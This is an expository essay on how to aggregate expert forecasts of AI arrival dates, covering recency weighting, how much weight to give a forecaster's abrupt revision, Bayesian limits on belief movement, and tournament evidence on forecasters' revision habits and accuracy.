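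Other pooling rules failed on this survey. Averaging years failed because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. For the number of years until full automation of occupations would be 50% likely, the mean answer was about 784,000 and the median was 70. The geometric mean of odds failed because many respondents gave probabilities of 0% or 100%, or had fitted curves that practically reached those values.

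One way around this is to raise every very low probability to a floor and cut every very high one to a ceiling, but the result then depends heavily on the limits. With limits of 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds came out close to the plain mean. Using the plain mean on this survey is therefore roughly like treating every probability below 10% as 10% and every one above 90% as 90%, which is odd when respondents were asked for their 10% and 90% years.

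Adamczewski chose the median for convenience, because taking the median of the years gives the same curve as taking the median of the probabilities, but had very low confidence that it was an improvement. The choice of curve to fit to each person's answers made hardly any difference to the aggregate.

### How old forecasts lose weight

Four of the five forecasts are a year old, though so far all five have counted as equally fresh. It's reasonable to expect forecasts to improve as the date approaches and information accumulates. *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Han, 2023) starts from this assumption and looks at how to weigh a forecast's recency against the advantage of a large crowd. It uses volunteers' forecasts of geopolitical events, made weeks or months ahead, and forecasts of a few economic indicators that professionals made for the European Central Bank, some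 of them several years ahead.

A simple approach is exponential discounting, in which a forecast loses the same fraction of its weight in every period:

weight = (1/2)^(age / half-life)

Hassoun and colleagues justify this shape by assuming that events which make earlier forecasts obsolete happen at random, at a constant average rate. The probability that no such event has happened since a forecast was made then shrinks exponentially with the forecast's age, and that probability is a natural weight.

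With a half-life of one year, each of the four older forecasts in our example has a weight of one half, and the fifth expert's new forecast has a weight of one. The mean is then 36% instead of 29%, the same as if the aggregator had doubled the fifth expert's person weight.

Another approach is to keep only the most recent fifth of the forecasts and weight them equally. This is sensible on a website with hundreds of forecasts per question. In a pool of five, the most recent fifth is the one expert who has just revised, so the pooled forecast becomes that expert's 70%.

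Neither approach accounts for whether the forecasts have shifted over time. Old forecasts are still useful if opinion has been stable since they were made, but nearly useless if a major event has changed everyone's mind. Hassoun and colleagues propose a method called Kairosis that estimates whether such a shift has occurred.

The method takes the forecasts on a question in the order in which people made them and considers each position in the sequence as the possible location of the last shift in opinion. For each position, it sorts the forecasts before and after into five bins, from 0–20% up to 80–100%. A position scores well if the forecasts on each side of it are concentrated in a few bins, which need not be the same bins on both sides. The method combines this score with a starting assumption that a shift occurs about once every ten forecasts, and so gets a probability that the last shift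 happened at each position. A forecast's weight is the probability that the last shift came before it:

weight of a forecast made at time *s* = P(last shift happened no later than *s*)

The pooled forecast is the median of the individual forecasts, weighted with these weights. In a simulated example with three possible positions for the shift, the estimated probabilities were 0.005 for the earliest, 0.959 for the middle one and 0.037 for the latest. Forecasts made between the first two positions therefore had a weight of about 0.005, those made between the middle and last positions about 0.96, and those made after the last one 1. When there is no clear shift, the weights stay close to those from ordinary exponential discounting.

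Hassoun and colleagues tested the rules on 650 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, which on average were open for 145 days and attracted 893 forecasts. They calculated the pool early, midway and late in the period each question was open. The skill scores below give the share of the gap between the plain median and a perfect forecast that each method closes, averaged over the questions. A negative score means the method did worse than the plain median.

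| Weights used in the median | Brier score | Skill, from Brier scores | Skill, from log scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.143 | 0 | 0 |
| Kairosis | 0.137 | 0.060 | 0.046 |
| Most recent fifth | 0.143 | −0.135 | −0.011 |
| Exponential discounting | 0.151 | −0.211 | −0.040 |

Kairosis improved the Brier score modestly, by about 4%. Surprisingly, the two simpler recency rules did no better than ignoring time. Keeping the most recent fifth of forecasts gave the same Brier score as the plain median. Its skill score was much worse, partly because the skill calculation heavily penalizes small errors on questions the crowd already had nearly right.

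Exponential discounting did worse on every measure. It may have discounted older forecasts too quickly, since at the rate used in the test a forecast lost half its weight after seven newer ones. With a slow enough rate, the rule becomes the plain median, which scored better. However, Hassoun and colleagues report that the rate they used was close to the best for this rule too.

The same test offers some evidence for using the median rather than the mean. With equal weights, the mean had a Brier score of 0.147, slightly worse than the median's 0.143. The mean was also worse under Kairosis and with the most recent fifth.

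A second test used more than 200 questions answered with a quantity instead of a probability, which makes them more like questions about dates. Kairosis again did better than the plain median, with a skill score of 0.042, but the margin was only about one and a half standard deviations, so it could be chance.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to AI timelines. The questions in each test stayed open for less than five months on average and drew hundreds or thousands of forecasts, while a timeline pool may have ten members who each submit one forecast a year. Kairosis detects shifts in a whole crowd, and one expert's jump to 70% is weak evidence of a shift when nobody else has moved. Even with a large crowd, the method can only track opinion. Hassoun and colleagues show four questions on which it followed a change of opinion that turned out to be right, and four on which it followed the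 crowd just as closely to the wrong answer.

### Recency rules favor people who revise

Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* still describes the site's pooled forecast, the Community Prediction, as a time-weighted combination of all individual forecasts. In November 2024, Metaculus retired a second figure that also took account of each user's track record.

Metaculus users have described the weights as proportional to e^√*n*, where *n* numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest. Metaculus may have changed the formula since, but it still works as an illustration. With five forecasts, the newest gets 32% of the weight and the oldest 9%. If our experts gave forecasts of 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 70%, in that order, the weighted median would be 30%, while the plain median would be 20%.

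Suppose the other four experts consider the news and confirm their old forecasts the next day, in the same order as before. The 70% is then the oldest forecast in the pool, so the weighted median falls back to 20%, even though nobody changed their mind that day.

Equal person weights don't make a pool neutral if a recency rule also applies, because an expert who revises gains weight at the expense of everyone who hasn't said anything lately. Some of the silent experts haven't looked at the question for a year, and discounting them is fair. But the rule also discounts those who follow the subject every week and see no reason to change. Metaculus users can avoid this by reaffirming their forecasts, but someone whose timeline appeared in an interview or a blog post has no similar option.

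Staleness can also be mistaken for a lack of skill. A reader of *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, a forum post about Metaculus's top forecasters, asked whether recency weighting might explain the crowd's entire advantage. If the best forecasters often fail to update old predictions, they will lose to a crowd that has seen more recent news, however good their judgment is.

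Removing stale forecasts can also shift the pooled forecast when none of the remaining forecasters has revised. Metaculus, which lets users withdraw their forecasts, gives the example of three forecasters at 80%, 60% and 20%, whose median is 60%. When the forecaster at 60% withdraws, the Community Prediction drops to 50%.

For a small pool of named experts, the simplest remedy is to ask all of them at the same time whether they stand by their forecasts. If the four in our example say yes, all five forecasts are equally current and the mean is 29%. If that isn't possible, the aggregator should at least date each forecast from the expert's last review of it, which may be much later than their last change. An aggregator who can't find out either date has to guess, and using a recency rule amounts to guessing that experts who haven't changed their forecasts haven't reviewed them either.

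### Averaging the old forecast with the new one

In all of these calculations the fifth expert's 70% has replaced the 20% completely. An aggregator who isn't sure about the revision can instead use a mixture of the two:

used = λ × new + (1 − λ) × old

Here λ is the revision weight, written as *r* in the earlier formula for the whole pool. At λ = 0.5, the aggregator uses 45% for the fifth expert, and the mean of the five forecasts is 24%, about the same as when the expert's person weight is halved. The geometric mean of odds is 22%, and the median stays at 20%.

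The best argument for averaging is that individual judgment is noisy. If someone answers the same question twice, some weeks apart and without learning anything in between, the errors in the two answers partly cancel when we average them. Psychologists call this the "crowd within". The size of the gain depends on how closely the errors resemble each other. If both answers are unbiased and equally accurate, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

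error of the average = (1 + ρ)/2 × error of either answer

where error means the expected squared error. One person's two answers will usually share most of their mistakes. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging removes only a tenth of the squared error, and two different people would usually do better.

An expert who revises after a year has normally learned something, so the two forecasts are not equally accurate. Bates and Granger dealt with this kind of problem in 1969, in work that McAndrew and colleagues credit with formalizing the idea of an optimal combination. They looked for the weights that make the variance of the combined error as small as possible. For an old and a new forecast by the same person, with typical errors σ₀ and σ₁, the best weight on the new one is

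λ = (σ₀² − ρσ₀σ₁) / (σ₀² + σ₁² − 2ρσ₀σ₁)

If the old forecast's typical error is twice the new one's, this gives the following weights.

| Correlation of the errors | Best λ | Forecast used | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 70% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 82.5% | 31.5% |

We should expect the middle row from an expert who updates well. Such an expert's new forecast already includes everything useful in the old one, so the best λ is exactly 1. A best λ below 1 means that the expert overreacts to news, while one above 1 means that the expert has been too cautious and the aggregator should revise the forecast further than the expert did.

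We can't tell from a single revision which of these rows applies. Estimating the errors and their correlation takes many revisions by the same person on questions that have since been settled. Such records are also needed to test whether shrinking revisions would have helped real forecasters. Without them, the crowd within is a weak reason to choose λ = 0.5. It shows that averaging two guesses from the same information is better than using one, but an abrupt revision is usually a sign that the information, or the expert's understanding of it, has changed.

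The pool also contains less noise than it seems to. An expert with a one-fifth share contributes only a fifth of their error, and independent errors by the other four already offset some of it. Discounting the revision is the greater risk, because if the 70% reflects real evidence, setting λ = 0.5 discards half of the only new information the pool has received all year.

Some aggregators apply a revision weight below 1 without realizing it. In the anonymous Metaculus data that Hassoun and colleagues used, a person's old forecast stayed in the stream after they made a new one. Suppose our aggregator also keeps the old forecast, and gives all five original forecasts a weight of one half and the new 70% a weight of one. The mean is 34%. The fifth expert's two entries together hold 43% of the weight, more than double the expert's original share. They are equivalent to a mixture of 20% and 70%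 with a λ of two thirds, so the aggregator still discounts the revision.

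## When a large revision is rational

An expert's move from 20% to 70% in a year doesn't by itself show that they made a mistake. Probability theory rules out some patterns of revision, but it allows larger single changes than critics of forecasters often assume.

### Today's forecast is the average of tomorrow's

The basic rule is that a forecaster's probability today must equal the expected value of their probability tomorrow. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), derives this in a few lines. If H is a claim and E is a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up, then

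P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Here P(H | E) is the probability the forecaster would give H after seeing E. The right-hand side is the average of the two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is. If that average is higher than the forecaster's current forecast, they should raise the current forecast.

Suppose our expert gives a 20% chance that the milestone will arrive by the end of 2030, and is waiting for a report on AI progress. The expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the report will be dramatic enough to justify raising the forecast to 70%. If the report is dull, the forecast has to fall to 7.5%, because 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 7.5% = 20%. The average change is zero, even though a dramatic report would raise the forecast by 50 points.

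Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) gives a more lopsided example. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election is about to open a newspaper that will settle the matter. They will almost certainly become one point more confident, but have a 1% chance of becoming 99 points less confident.

The rule does limit how often large rises can happen. As Carlsmith points out, the chance that a probability will grow *x*-fold can't be more than 1/*x*, or those outcomes alone would pull the average above today's figure. A rise from 20% to 70% is a 3.5-fold increase, so the expert should have given it at most a 29% chance beforehand. For an expert who started at 2%, the limit on reaching 70% would have been about 3%. The same limit applies to falls, because a fall raises the probability that the milestone will *not* arrive. An expert who drops from 70% to 20% raises that probability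 from 30% to 80%, and should have given this at most a 37.5% chance.

### Did evidence that strong arrive?

A move from 20% to 70% needs evidence with a Bayes factor of 9.3. An aggregator can test such a revision by estimating how likely the expert would have been to see the same evidence if the milestone were not going to arrive by 2030. For the revision to be rational, that probability can be at most 1/9.3, or about 11%, even if the evidence was certain to appear if the milestone does arrive.

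| Revision | Bayes factor needed | Highest possible chance of seeing the evidence if the milestone isn't coming |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 1.7 | 58% |
| 20% to 50% | 4 | 25% |
| 20% to 70% | 9.3 | 11% |
| 20% to 90% | 36 | 3% |
| 2% to 70% | 114 | 0.9% |

An unexpected doubling in the pace of AI research might justify the move to 70%, but a new record on an AI benchmark would not, because new records are likely whether the milestone is five years away or thirty.

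The evidence can also come in several pieces, whose Bayes factors multiply if the pieces are independent given whether the milestone will arrive. Two pieces with a factor of three each are about enough, and so are a dozen with a factor of 1.2 each. An expert who publishes once a year may well have seen a dozen such pieces since the last forecast. But a dozen records set by the same new model are not independent, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

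People tend to revise their beliefs too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports this pattern in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. A 50-point jump after an impressive product demonstration therefore deserves suspicion, but the same jump after very strong evidence may be too small.

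A change in a median date has no single Bayes factor. When the expert in the earlier example moves their median from 2050 to 2030 in 2026, and each forecast assumes a constant annual chance of arrival, the odds of arrival rise by a factor of 7 by 2028, 8 by 2030, and 63 by 2050. The chance of arrival after 2050 falls from 50% to less than 2%. The expert may have good reasons for thinking that AI could arrive soon but much weaker ones for ruling out a long wait, so an aggregator should check the late dates as well as the early ones.

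### Testing a series of revisions

Sometimes the aggregator can't judge the evidence, because it is too technical or the expert hasn't explained it. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that needs only the forecasts themselves. For a series of probabilities *p*₀, *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, it compares

movement = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)² + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *p*ₙ₋₁)²

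uncertainty reduction = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − *p*ₙ(1 − *p*ₙ)

The quantity *p*(1 − *p*) measures uncertainty. It is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For a Bayesian, meaning someone who updates exactly as probability theory requires, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average. To see why, take a single change from *p* to *q*. A little algebra shows that

movement − uncertainty reduction = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

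The expected-value rule makes the average of *q* equal to *p*, so the right-hand side averages zero, whatever kind of evidence the forecaster expected.

| Forecasts | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 90% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 30%, 70%, 30%, 70% | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 20%, 70% | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| 20%, 7.5% | 0.016 | 0.091 | −0.075 |

The forecaster who swings between 30% and 70% has changed their mind three times and is no more certain than at the start. Our expert, who goes from 20% to 70%, also seems to overreact, having moved a long way and ended up less certain. The last row shows the same expert after a dull report. The dramatic report had a 20% chance and the dull one 80%, so the average difference is 0.2 × 0.30 − 0.8 × 0.075 = 0. The expert updated perfectly in both cases, but the update looks excessive to an aggregator who sees only the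 jump.

The match in the top row isn't evidence of that forecaster's skill. The difference is always zero for a change that starts at exactly 50%, so the test can't detect a mistake there.

A single series of forecasts is rarely enough to show that someone is revising irrationally. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and the question is eventually settled, which reduces the uncertainty to zero. If the forecaster is rational, movement must average 0.25. Since movement can't be negative, it can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time, or the average would be too high. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to 2.69 with a more careful proof, and their calculations suggest that the true figure is about 1.31. Each swing between 30% and 70% adds only 0.16, so reaching even the lowest cutoff would take about eight swings.

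Showing that someone has moved too little is even harder. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, a politician will win an election unless they commit a gaffe, which could happen on any day of the campaign. An observer who starts at 50% becomes slightly more confident after each day without a gaffe and is certain by election day. Yet the observer's total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, is almost zero because each change is tiny.

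Luck averages out over many series. Over 200 independent questions that all start at 50%, a Bayesian's movement should total about 50, and Augenblick and Rabin show that it will be between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time. Their main test is more sensitive. It averages the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction over every change, including those on questions that are still open, and checks whether that average is further from zero than chance would explain. They recommend using it only when total movement is at least 3. That would take 12 revisions as large as our expert's, or 300 revisions of ten points each, and few people who forecast AI timelines have published nearly that many.

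The test works well on betting markets, where data are plentiful. Augenblick and Rabin treated the odds on Betfair, a British betting exchange, as probabilities and followed them during more than 286,000 sporting events between 2006 and 2014. Movement was 1.046 times uncertainty reduction, and only 1.012 times once they removed very small trades. For volunteers in a geopolitical forecasting tournament, the ratio was 1.20. Prices can therefore change sharply during a match without moving much more than they should overall. Even a very large jump can be reasonable. In a baseball website's algorithm, one home run in 2008 raised a team's chance of winning from 26.8% to 59.6%, a Bayes factor of about four, yet the algorithm's forecasts moved slightly too little overall.

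Infrequent publishing doesn't bias the test. An expert who updates every January produces the same series as someone who receives a whole year's news on one day, so movement and uncertainty reduction still match on average. Only the size of the steps changes. Because the test squares each change, a single 50-point jump counts as much as 2,500 one-point changes. According to a comment on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, someone who starts at 20% and only ever moves one point at a time should expect to make 1,600 changes before reaching certainty. Forecasters who almost never make small changes should therefore expect to make some big ones.

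The test needs probabilities, but most AI forecasters publish dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could be likely for some Bayesian if the possible outcomes can be extreme enough in both directions. Dates are limited in one direction, because the milestone can't arrive in the past. In 2026, an expert whose mean date is 2030 should therefore see at most a 29% chance of ever moving it to 2040 or later. But a move from 2040 to 2030 could be likely, because a small chance of a date thousands of years away could balance it. To test a series of mean dates, the aggregator would also need to know how uncertain the expert was, because the expected movement in the mean equals the expected fall in the variance. Medians don't have to follow the expected-value rule. An aggregator who wants to use the test should repeatedly ask each expert for the probability that the milestone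 arrives by the same fixed year.

### Dates that drift in one direction

A forecast that moves steadily in one direction may mean the forecaster is reacting too slowly. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) quotes and criticises Yudkowsky's complaint that Metaculus users "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" on AI. He thought a sane person's beliefs should instead follow a random walk.

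Gregory Lewis replied in *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2022) that the expected-value rule constrains only the average of future forecasts. If the possible changes are skewed, with a likely small change one way and an unlikely large change the other way, a good forecaster will usually drift. The commonest case is a deadline. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a milestone will arrive within five years, and that it is equally likely to arrive in any year that it hasn't yet arrived. As long as nothing happens, the forecast for the original deadline should go like this:

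| Years left | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival by the deadline | 50% | 43% | 34% | 24% | 13% | 0% |

Half the time, a forecaster who makes no mistakes will go all the way down this list. In the first year, the forecast has an 87% chance of falling to 43% and a 13% chance of jumping to 100%, which balance out to an average of about 50%.

Lewis argues that drift is normal even without a deadline. In January 2022 he would have given Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. If Macron was the favourite, the next piece of news was more likely to be good for him than bad. Good news might raise the forecast to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%, which averages to 60% if good news is twice as likely as bad.

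Yudkowsky's own essay on the expected-value rule allows for this, since it describes likely weak evidence in one direction balancing unlikely strong evidence in the other. Lewis is therefore right about the mathematics. But skew can only make small changes predictable, and large ones still have to come as a surprise. For example, a forecaster can't be 80% sure that their probability will rise by more than a factor of 1.25, such as from 20% to above 25%.

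As time passes without AI arriving, a forecaster's median arrival date should usually move later, by one year per year if the chance of arrival stays constant. It can move faster if the forecaster thinks a long wait is a sign of a longer one to come. Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later in the nine months to January 2026. With a constant chance of arrival, the passage of time explains about nine months of that shift, so most of it needed some other reason.

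The passage of time can't explain a forecast date that keeps getting earlier, but skew sometimes can. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance of AI in about 2035 and a 30% chance of a long delay until about 2085, which gives a mean date of 2050. Most likely, the delay will gradually come to look less plausible and the mean will move earlier, to 2035. This is balanced by a 30% chance that the mean will move later, to 2085. The median, however, would stay close to 2035 until the delay began to look more likely than not, so skew is a weaker explanation for a *median* that keeps getting earlier. Such a median normally requires a run of evidence that the forecaster didn't expect.

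Drift on one question can't settle whether AI forecasters have been sluggish. Lewis suggests checking calibration over many questions. If a forecaster is sluggish, their later forecasts on each question should be more underconfident than their first ones. Many of the people whose forecasts FutureSearch charted also moved to later dates in 2025 and then to earlier dates in 2026, which isn't a steady drift.

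A crowd's repeated movement towards someone's position also doesn't prove much. Lewis imagines ten events that a well-calibrated crowd puts at 90% each and an overconfident forecaster puts at 99%. Nine of them happen, so the crowd moves towards the overconfident forecaster nine times out of ten. But that forecaster's average Brier score is worse, at 0.098 against 0.090 for the crowd. Yudkowsky may have been years ahead of Metaculus, but Jotto999 objects that he had no meaningful forecasting track record to show it, though he credits Yudkowsky for agreeing to public bets.

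### Three sources of a jump

A large revision can come from new data, from a new argument about old data, or from discarding a model. Each has different consequences for the expert's earlier forecast.

If the jump comes from new data, the earlier forecast may have been good when the expert made it. In our example, the right forecast was 20% before the dramatic report and 70% after it. The aggregator can check, as above, whether the evidence was strong enough to justify the jump, and doesn't need to explain the old forecast any further.

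When a new argument prompts a revision, the earlier forecast was a mistake even given what was known at the time. Carlsmith once estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070, and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Soon after publishing, he noticed that these figures implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI existed, and that he would be far more worried than that when actually facing it. He concluded that 5% was too low, although nothing in the world had changed.

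The expected-value rule describes someone who has already worked out everything their evidence implies. Real forecasters haven't, so they will sometimes make jumps that an ideal Bayesian would not, and sticking to the old number for consistency would be worse. Carlsmith advises just saying "oops". Reading the argument behind the revision is useful for the aggregator because, if it is sound, it probably applies to other forecasts in the pool too, and the people who made them may not have heard it.

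The most abrupt jumps can occur when an expert discards a model. Suppose an expert relies mainly on a slow model of AI progress, which gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2030, but puts one seventh of the weight on a fast model, which gives an 80% chance. The combined forecast is 20%. The expert then observes something that had a 2% chance under the slow model and a 72% chance under the fast one. Because the observation was 36 times as likely under the fast model, that model's weight rises to six sevenths and the forecast rises to 70%. The AI Futures Project faced an observation of this kind in November 2026, when METR's estimate implied a speed-up that the project's model had given less than a 4% chance.

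When a model fails like this, the aggregator should stop using everything that came from it, including the old forecast's probabilities for distant dates and any other forecast in the pool that relied on the same model. If the expert had given the fast model no weight, the old forecast was also overconfident, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Switching models may still be sensible, but the expert had left out a possibility that turned out to matter.

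Forecasters can change their model without changing their forecast much. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their method based on task length had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows what task length an Automated Coder would need to handle, or whether any length would be enough. Their dates hardly moved when they added other methods, which is a reason to trust the earlier forecast more.

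Many revisions have mixed sources. The AI Futures Project based its April 2026 forecasts on new models' results, a new version of METR's measurements, a new analysis of old data and Kokotajlo's lower requirement for an Automated Coder. With a list like this, an aggregator can accept the part of a revision that comes from data and examine more closely the part that comes from a changed assumption.

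### Should the expert have seen it coming?

A common objection to abrupt revisions is that an expert who makes a large revision on public evidence should have foreseen that evidence. The expected-value rule makes this objection precise. If a forecaster at probability *p* thought a piece of evidence had a chance *q* of appearing, their forecast after seeing it can't be higher than *p*/*q*. An expert at 20% who thought the evidence had an even chance of appearing can go no higher than 40%. An expert who goes from 20% to 70% must have thought the evidence at most 29% likely, or made a mistake before or after it appeared. Carlsmith worries about this mistake in people who fully expect the next AI model to be impressive and become much more alarmed when it is.

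In 2022, after DeepMind announced Gato, a single AI system that handled both language and games, Metaculus users brought forward their dates for a weak form of AGI. Yudkowsky thought they had been waiting for "an obvious whack on the head". In the comments on Jotto999's post, Kokotajlo agreed that they should have moved earlier, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published.

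David Johnston, one of the forecasters, replied that he had doubted anyone would bother to build a single system that could do several kinds of task, as the question required. He said Gato removed this doubt, so he moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026, even though Gato revealed little about what AI could do. This is a good answer to the objection, although Johnston gave it after the fact and added that he tends to defer somewhat to the other forecasters. News can therefore be strong evidence about how a question will resolve even when it is weak evidence about the technology.

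The objection is weaker for the November 2026 revisions. METR drew on Anthropic's internal data, which other forecasters hadn't seen, and some of the public evidence had pointed the other way. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Mowshowitz's complaint that people should have revised months earlier relies on AI companies' statements about themselves. A forecaster who doubted those statements because the companies had an interest in making them could reasonably be surprised by METR's report, but a large jump is harder to justify for someone who had thought the statements were probably true.

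Even when the objection succeeds, it counts against the old forecast rather than the new one. An expert who moves to 70% today but should have done so a year ago is late, but 70% may still be right, so lateness is no reason for a low revision weight. If the evidence was foreseeable a year ago and is public now, the four pool members who still haven't revised their forecasts have more to explain than the one who has.

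## What the pattern of revisions says about skill

Most AI timeline questions are still unresolved, so few experts have accuracy scores on them. But the best-known experts have published several revisions to their forecasts. If good forecasters revise differently from bad ones, an aggregator could use those revisions to judge an expert's skill before the questions resolve.

The best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, the winning team. The forecasters answered 481 geopolitical questions, which had a median length of 81 days, and could change their probabilities at any time. They worked alone, without seeing one another's forecasts.

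The study measured how often each person revised and by how much. Someone who goes from 25% to 45% and then to 9% has made changes of 20 and 36 percentage points, an average of 28. The average participant made two forecasts per question, and their changes averaged 20 points.

Eventful questions tend to produce both large revisions and bad scores, so large revisions could look like a sign of poor skill when they only reflect hard questions. To avoid this, Atanasov and colleagues randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured revisions on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this with 50 splits. They also compared each score with other people's scores on the same question.

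The table divides the participants at the median revision size (19 points) and the median number of forecasts per question (1.6). The tournament used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so these scores are double what they would be on the scale used so far.

| Revisions | People | Mean Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 |
| Large, frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 |
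| Small, infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 |
| Large, infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 |

People who made small, frequent revisions did best by a wide margin. But people who made large, frequent revisions did slightly better than people who made small, infrequent ones, so we can infer little about an expert's skill from the size of their revisions unless we also know how many they made.

The size of people's revisions was consistent, with a correlation of 0.79 between the two halves, slightly higher than the 0.75 for Brier scores. Larger revisions on one half went with worse Brier scores on the other, with a correlation of 0.45. The pattern also held among 175 superforecasters, whose revisions averaged only 11 points.

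People who often re-entered the same forecast were slightly less accurate than others who revised as often and by as much, so sticking to a forecast was not a sign of skill either.

### The old forecast and the new one

The most useful result for an aggregator facing an abrupt revision compares each person's first and last forecasts on a question. The figures below show how many standard deviations worse the Brier score was when a habit was one standard deviation stronger. A negative figure means the score was better.

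| Habit | First forecast | Last forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Larger revisions | 0.121 | 0.044 |
| More frequent revisions | 0.007 | −0.181 |

Large revisions were strongly associated with an inaccurate first forecast, but only weakly with an inaccurate final one. Forecasters who started far from the right answer had more to correct, and most of them seem to have corrected it. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that forecasters generally had a good sense of how much to trust their earlier estimates.

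This matters for the choice between person weight and revision weight. When an expert jumps from 20% to 70%, the size of the jump is evidence mainly against the 20%. Lowering the revision weight in response shifts some weight back to the 20%, the forecast that is more likely to be bad. The case for lowering the person weight is better, but it is weak if only the new forecast counts.

Revision size is an even weaker sign of skill if the expert has a track record. When the study controlled for past accuracy, the coefficient for revision size on a person's overall score fell from 0.098 to 0.024, compared with 0.173 for past accuracy. Revision patterns are therefore mostly a substitute for a track record and add little when one is available.

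Frequent revisers had ordinary first forecasts and improved from there. They logged in more often and clicked on more news links, so they probably benefited from more information. People who made small revisions didn't show this extra effort, but they scored higher on reasoning tests and made better first forecasts.

A randomised experiment within the tournament supports the same conclusion. About half the participants took an hour of training in using base rates (how often similar events have happened before), combining sources and updating on news. The training improved their accuracy by roughly 8% to 10%. Their revisions were also 12% smaller on average, although they were not taught to make small ones. Using base rates probably gave them better initial forecasts, which needed less correction.

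### Would smaller revisions have helped?

Atanasov and colleagues tested whether forecasters should make smaller revisions, or whether an aggregator should shrink large ones. They rescaled everyone's revisions to between 70% and 130% of their actual size and scored the last forecast again. At 70%, the forecaster who went from 25% to 45% to 9% would have gone from 25% to 39% to about 14%. That final 14% is the same as a weighted average of the original first and last forecasts, with a revision weight of 0.7 on the last.

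Shrinking the revisions worsened scores by up to 4%. Enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved scores, but only by 0.3%. Larger revisions would have been best for 65% of participants and smaller ones for 25%, while the other 10% would not have gained from any change.

This is a fairly direct argument against using a revision weight below 1 by default. A low weight could still be right for a particular person, since a quarter of participants revised too much. But Atanasov and colleagues did not recommend adjusting people individually, because a person's usual revision size didn't predict the best adjustment well enough.

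Choosing the right forecasters mattered far more than adjusting their forecasts. Forecasters who made small revisions had a mean Brier score of 0.22 on their last forecasts, compared with 0.29 for those who made large ones.

Although most people would have gained from larger revisions, the same data also seem to show that forecasts moved too much. The movement test from the previous section compares how far forecasts move with how much uncertainty there was to resolve. By this test, the average excess movement was 0.074 for people who made large revisions and 0.006 for those who made small ones.

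Both can be true if the first forecasts were overconfident. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to each of a set of events, half of which happen, and later lowers all these forecasts to 60%. The right forecast is 50%, so the revision was too small. The table shows how rescaling the revision changes the ordinary Brier score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Size of the revision | Final forecast | Brier score |
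|---|---|---|
| 70% of actual | 69% | 0.286 |
| Actual | 60% | 0.260 |
| 130% of actual | 51% | 0.250 |

Yet this person fails the movement test badly. The initial forecast of 90% implies an uncertainty of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The revision adds 0.09 of movement and the final jump from 60% to the outcome adds an average of 0.26, so total movement is 0.35, which exceeds the initial uncertainty by 0.26. This excess comes from starting with too much confidence. A 30% larger revision would have raised it to about 0.31, even though it would have made the final forecast more accurate.

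*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) points out that the measure counts this final jump, so an inaccurate last forecast also raises it. High excess movement can therefore come from an inaccurate first forecast, an inaccurate last one, or too much back-and-forth in between. Only too much back-and-forth is a reason to shrink a revision.

### Weak and strong evidence

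People do overreact to weak evidence, as the previous section mentioned. Augenblick and colleagues suggest this is because people can usually tell which way a piece of news points but not how strong it is, so they treat all news as closer to medium strength than it is.

They tested this with 500 people and two decks of cards. One deck had more diamonds and the other had more spades, in mirrored proportions. A computer picked a deck at random and drew a card, and participants gave the probability that the card came from each deck. The strength of this evidence depended on the mix of suits, with Bayes factors ranging from barely above 1 when the mix was nearly even to about 20 when it was most lopsided.

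Participants treated the weakest cards as about twice as strong as they were, and strong cards as weaker than they were. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at cards with a 64% chance of pointing to the right deck, a Bayes factor of about 1.8. Psychologists had mostly concluded from similar experiments that people react too little. But in the 21 earlier papers that Augenblick and colleagues cite, every card or similar signal was right at least 60% of the time, so those experiments had hardly tested weak evidence.

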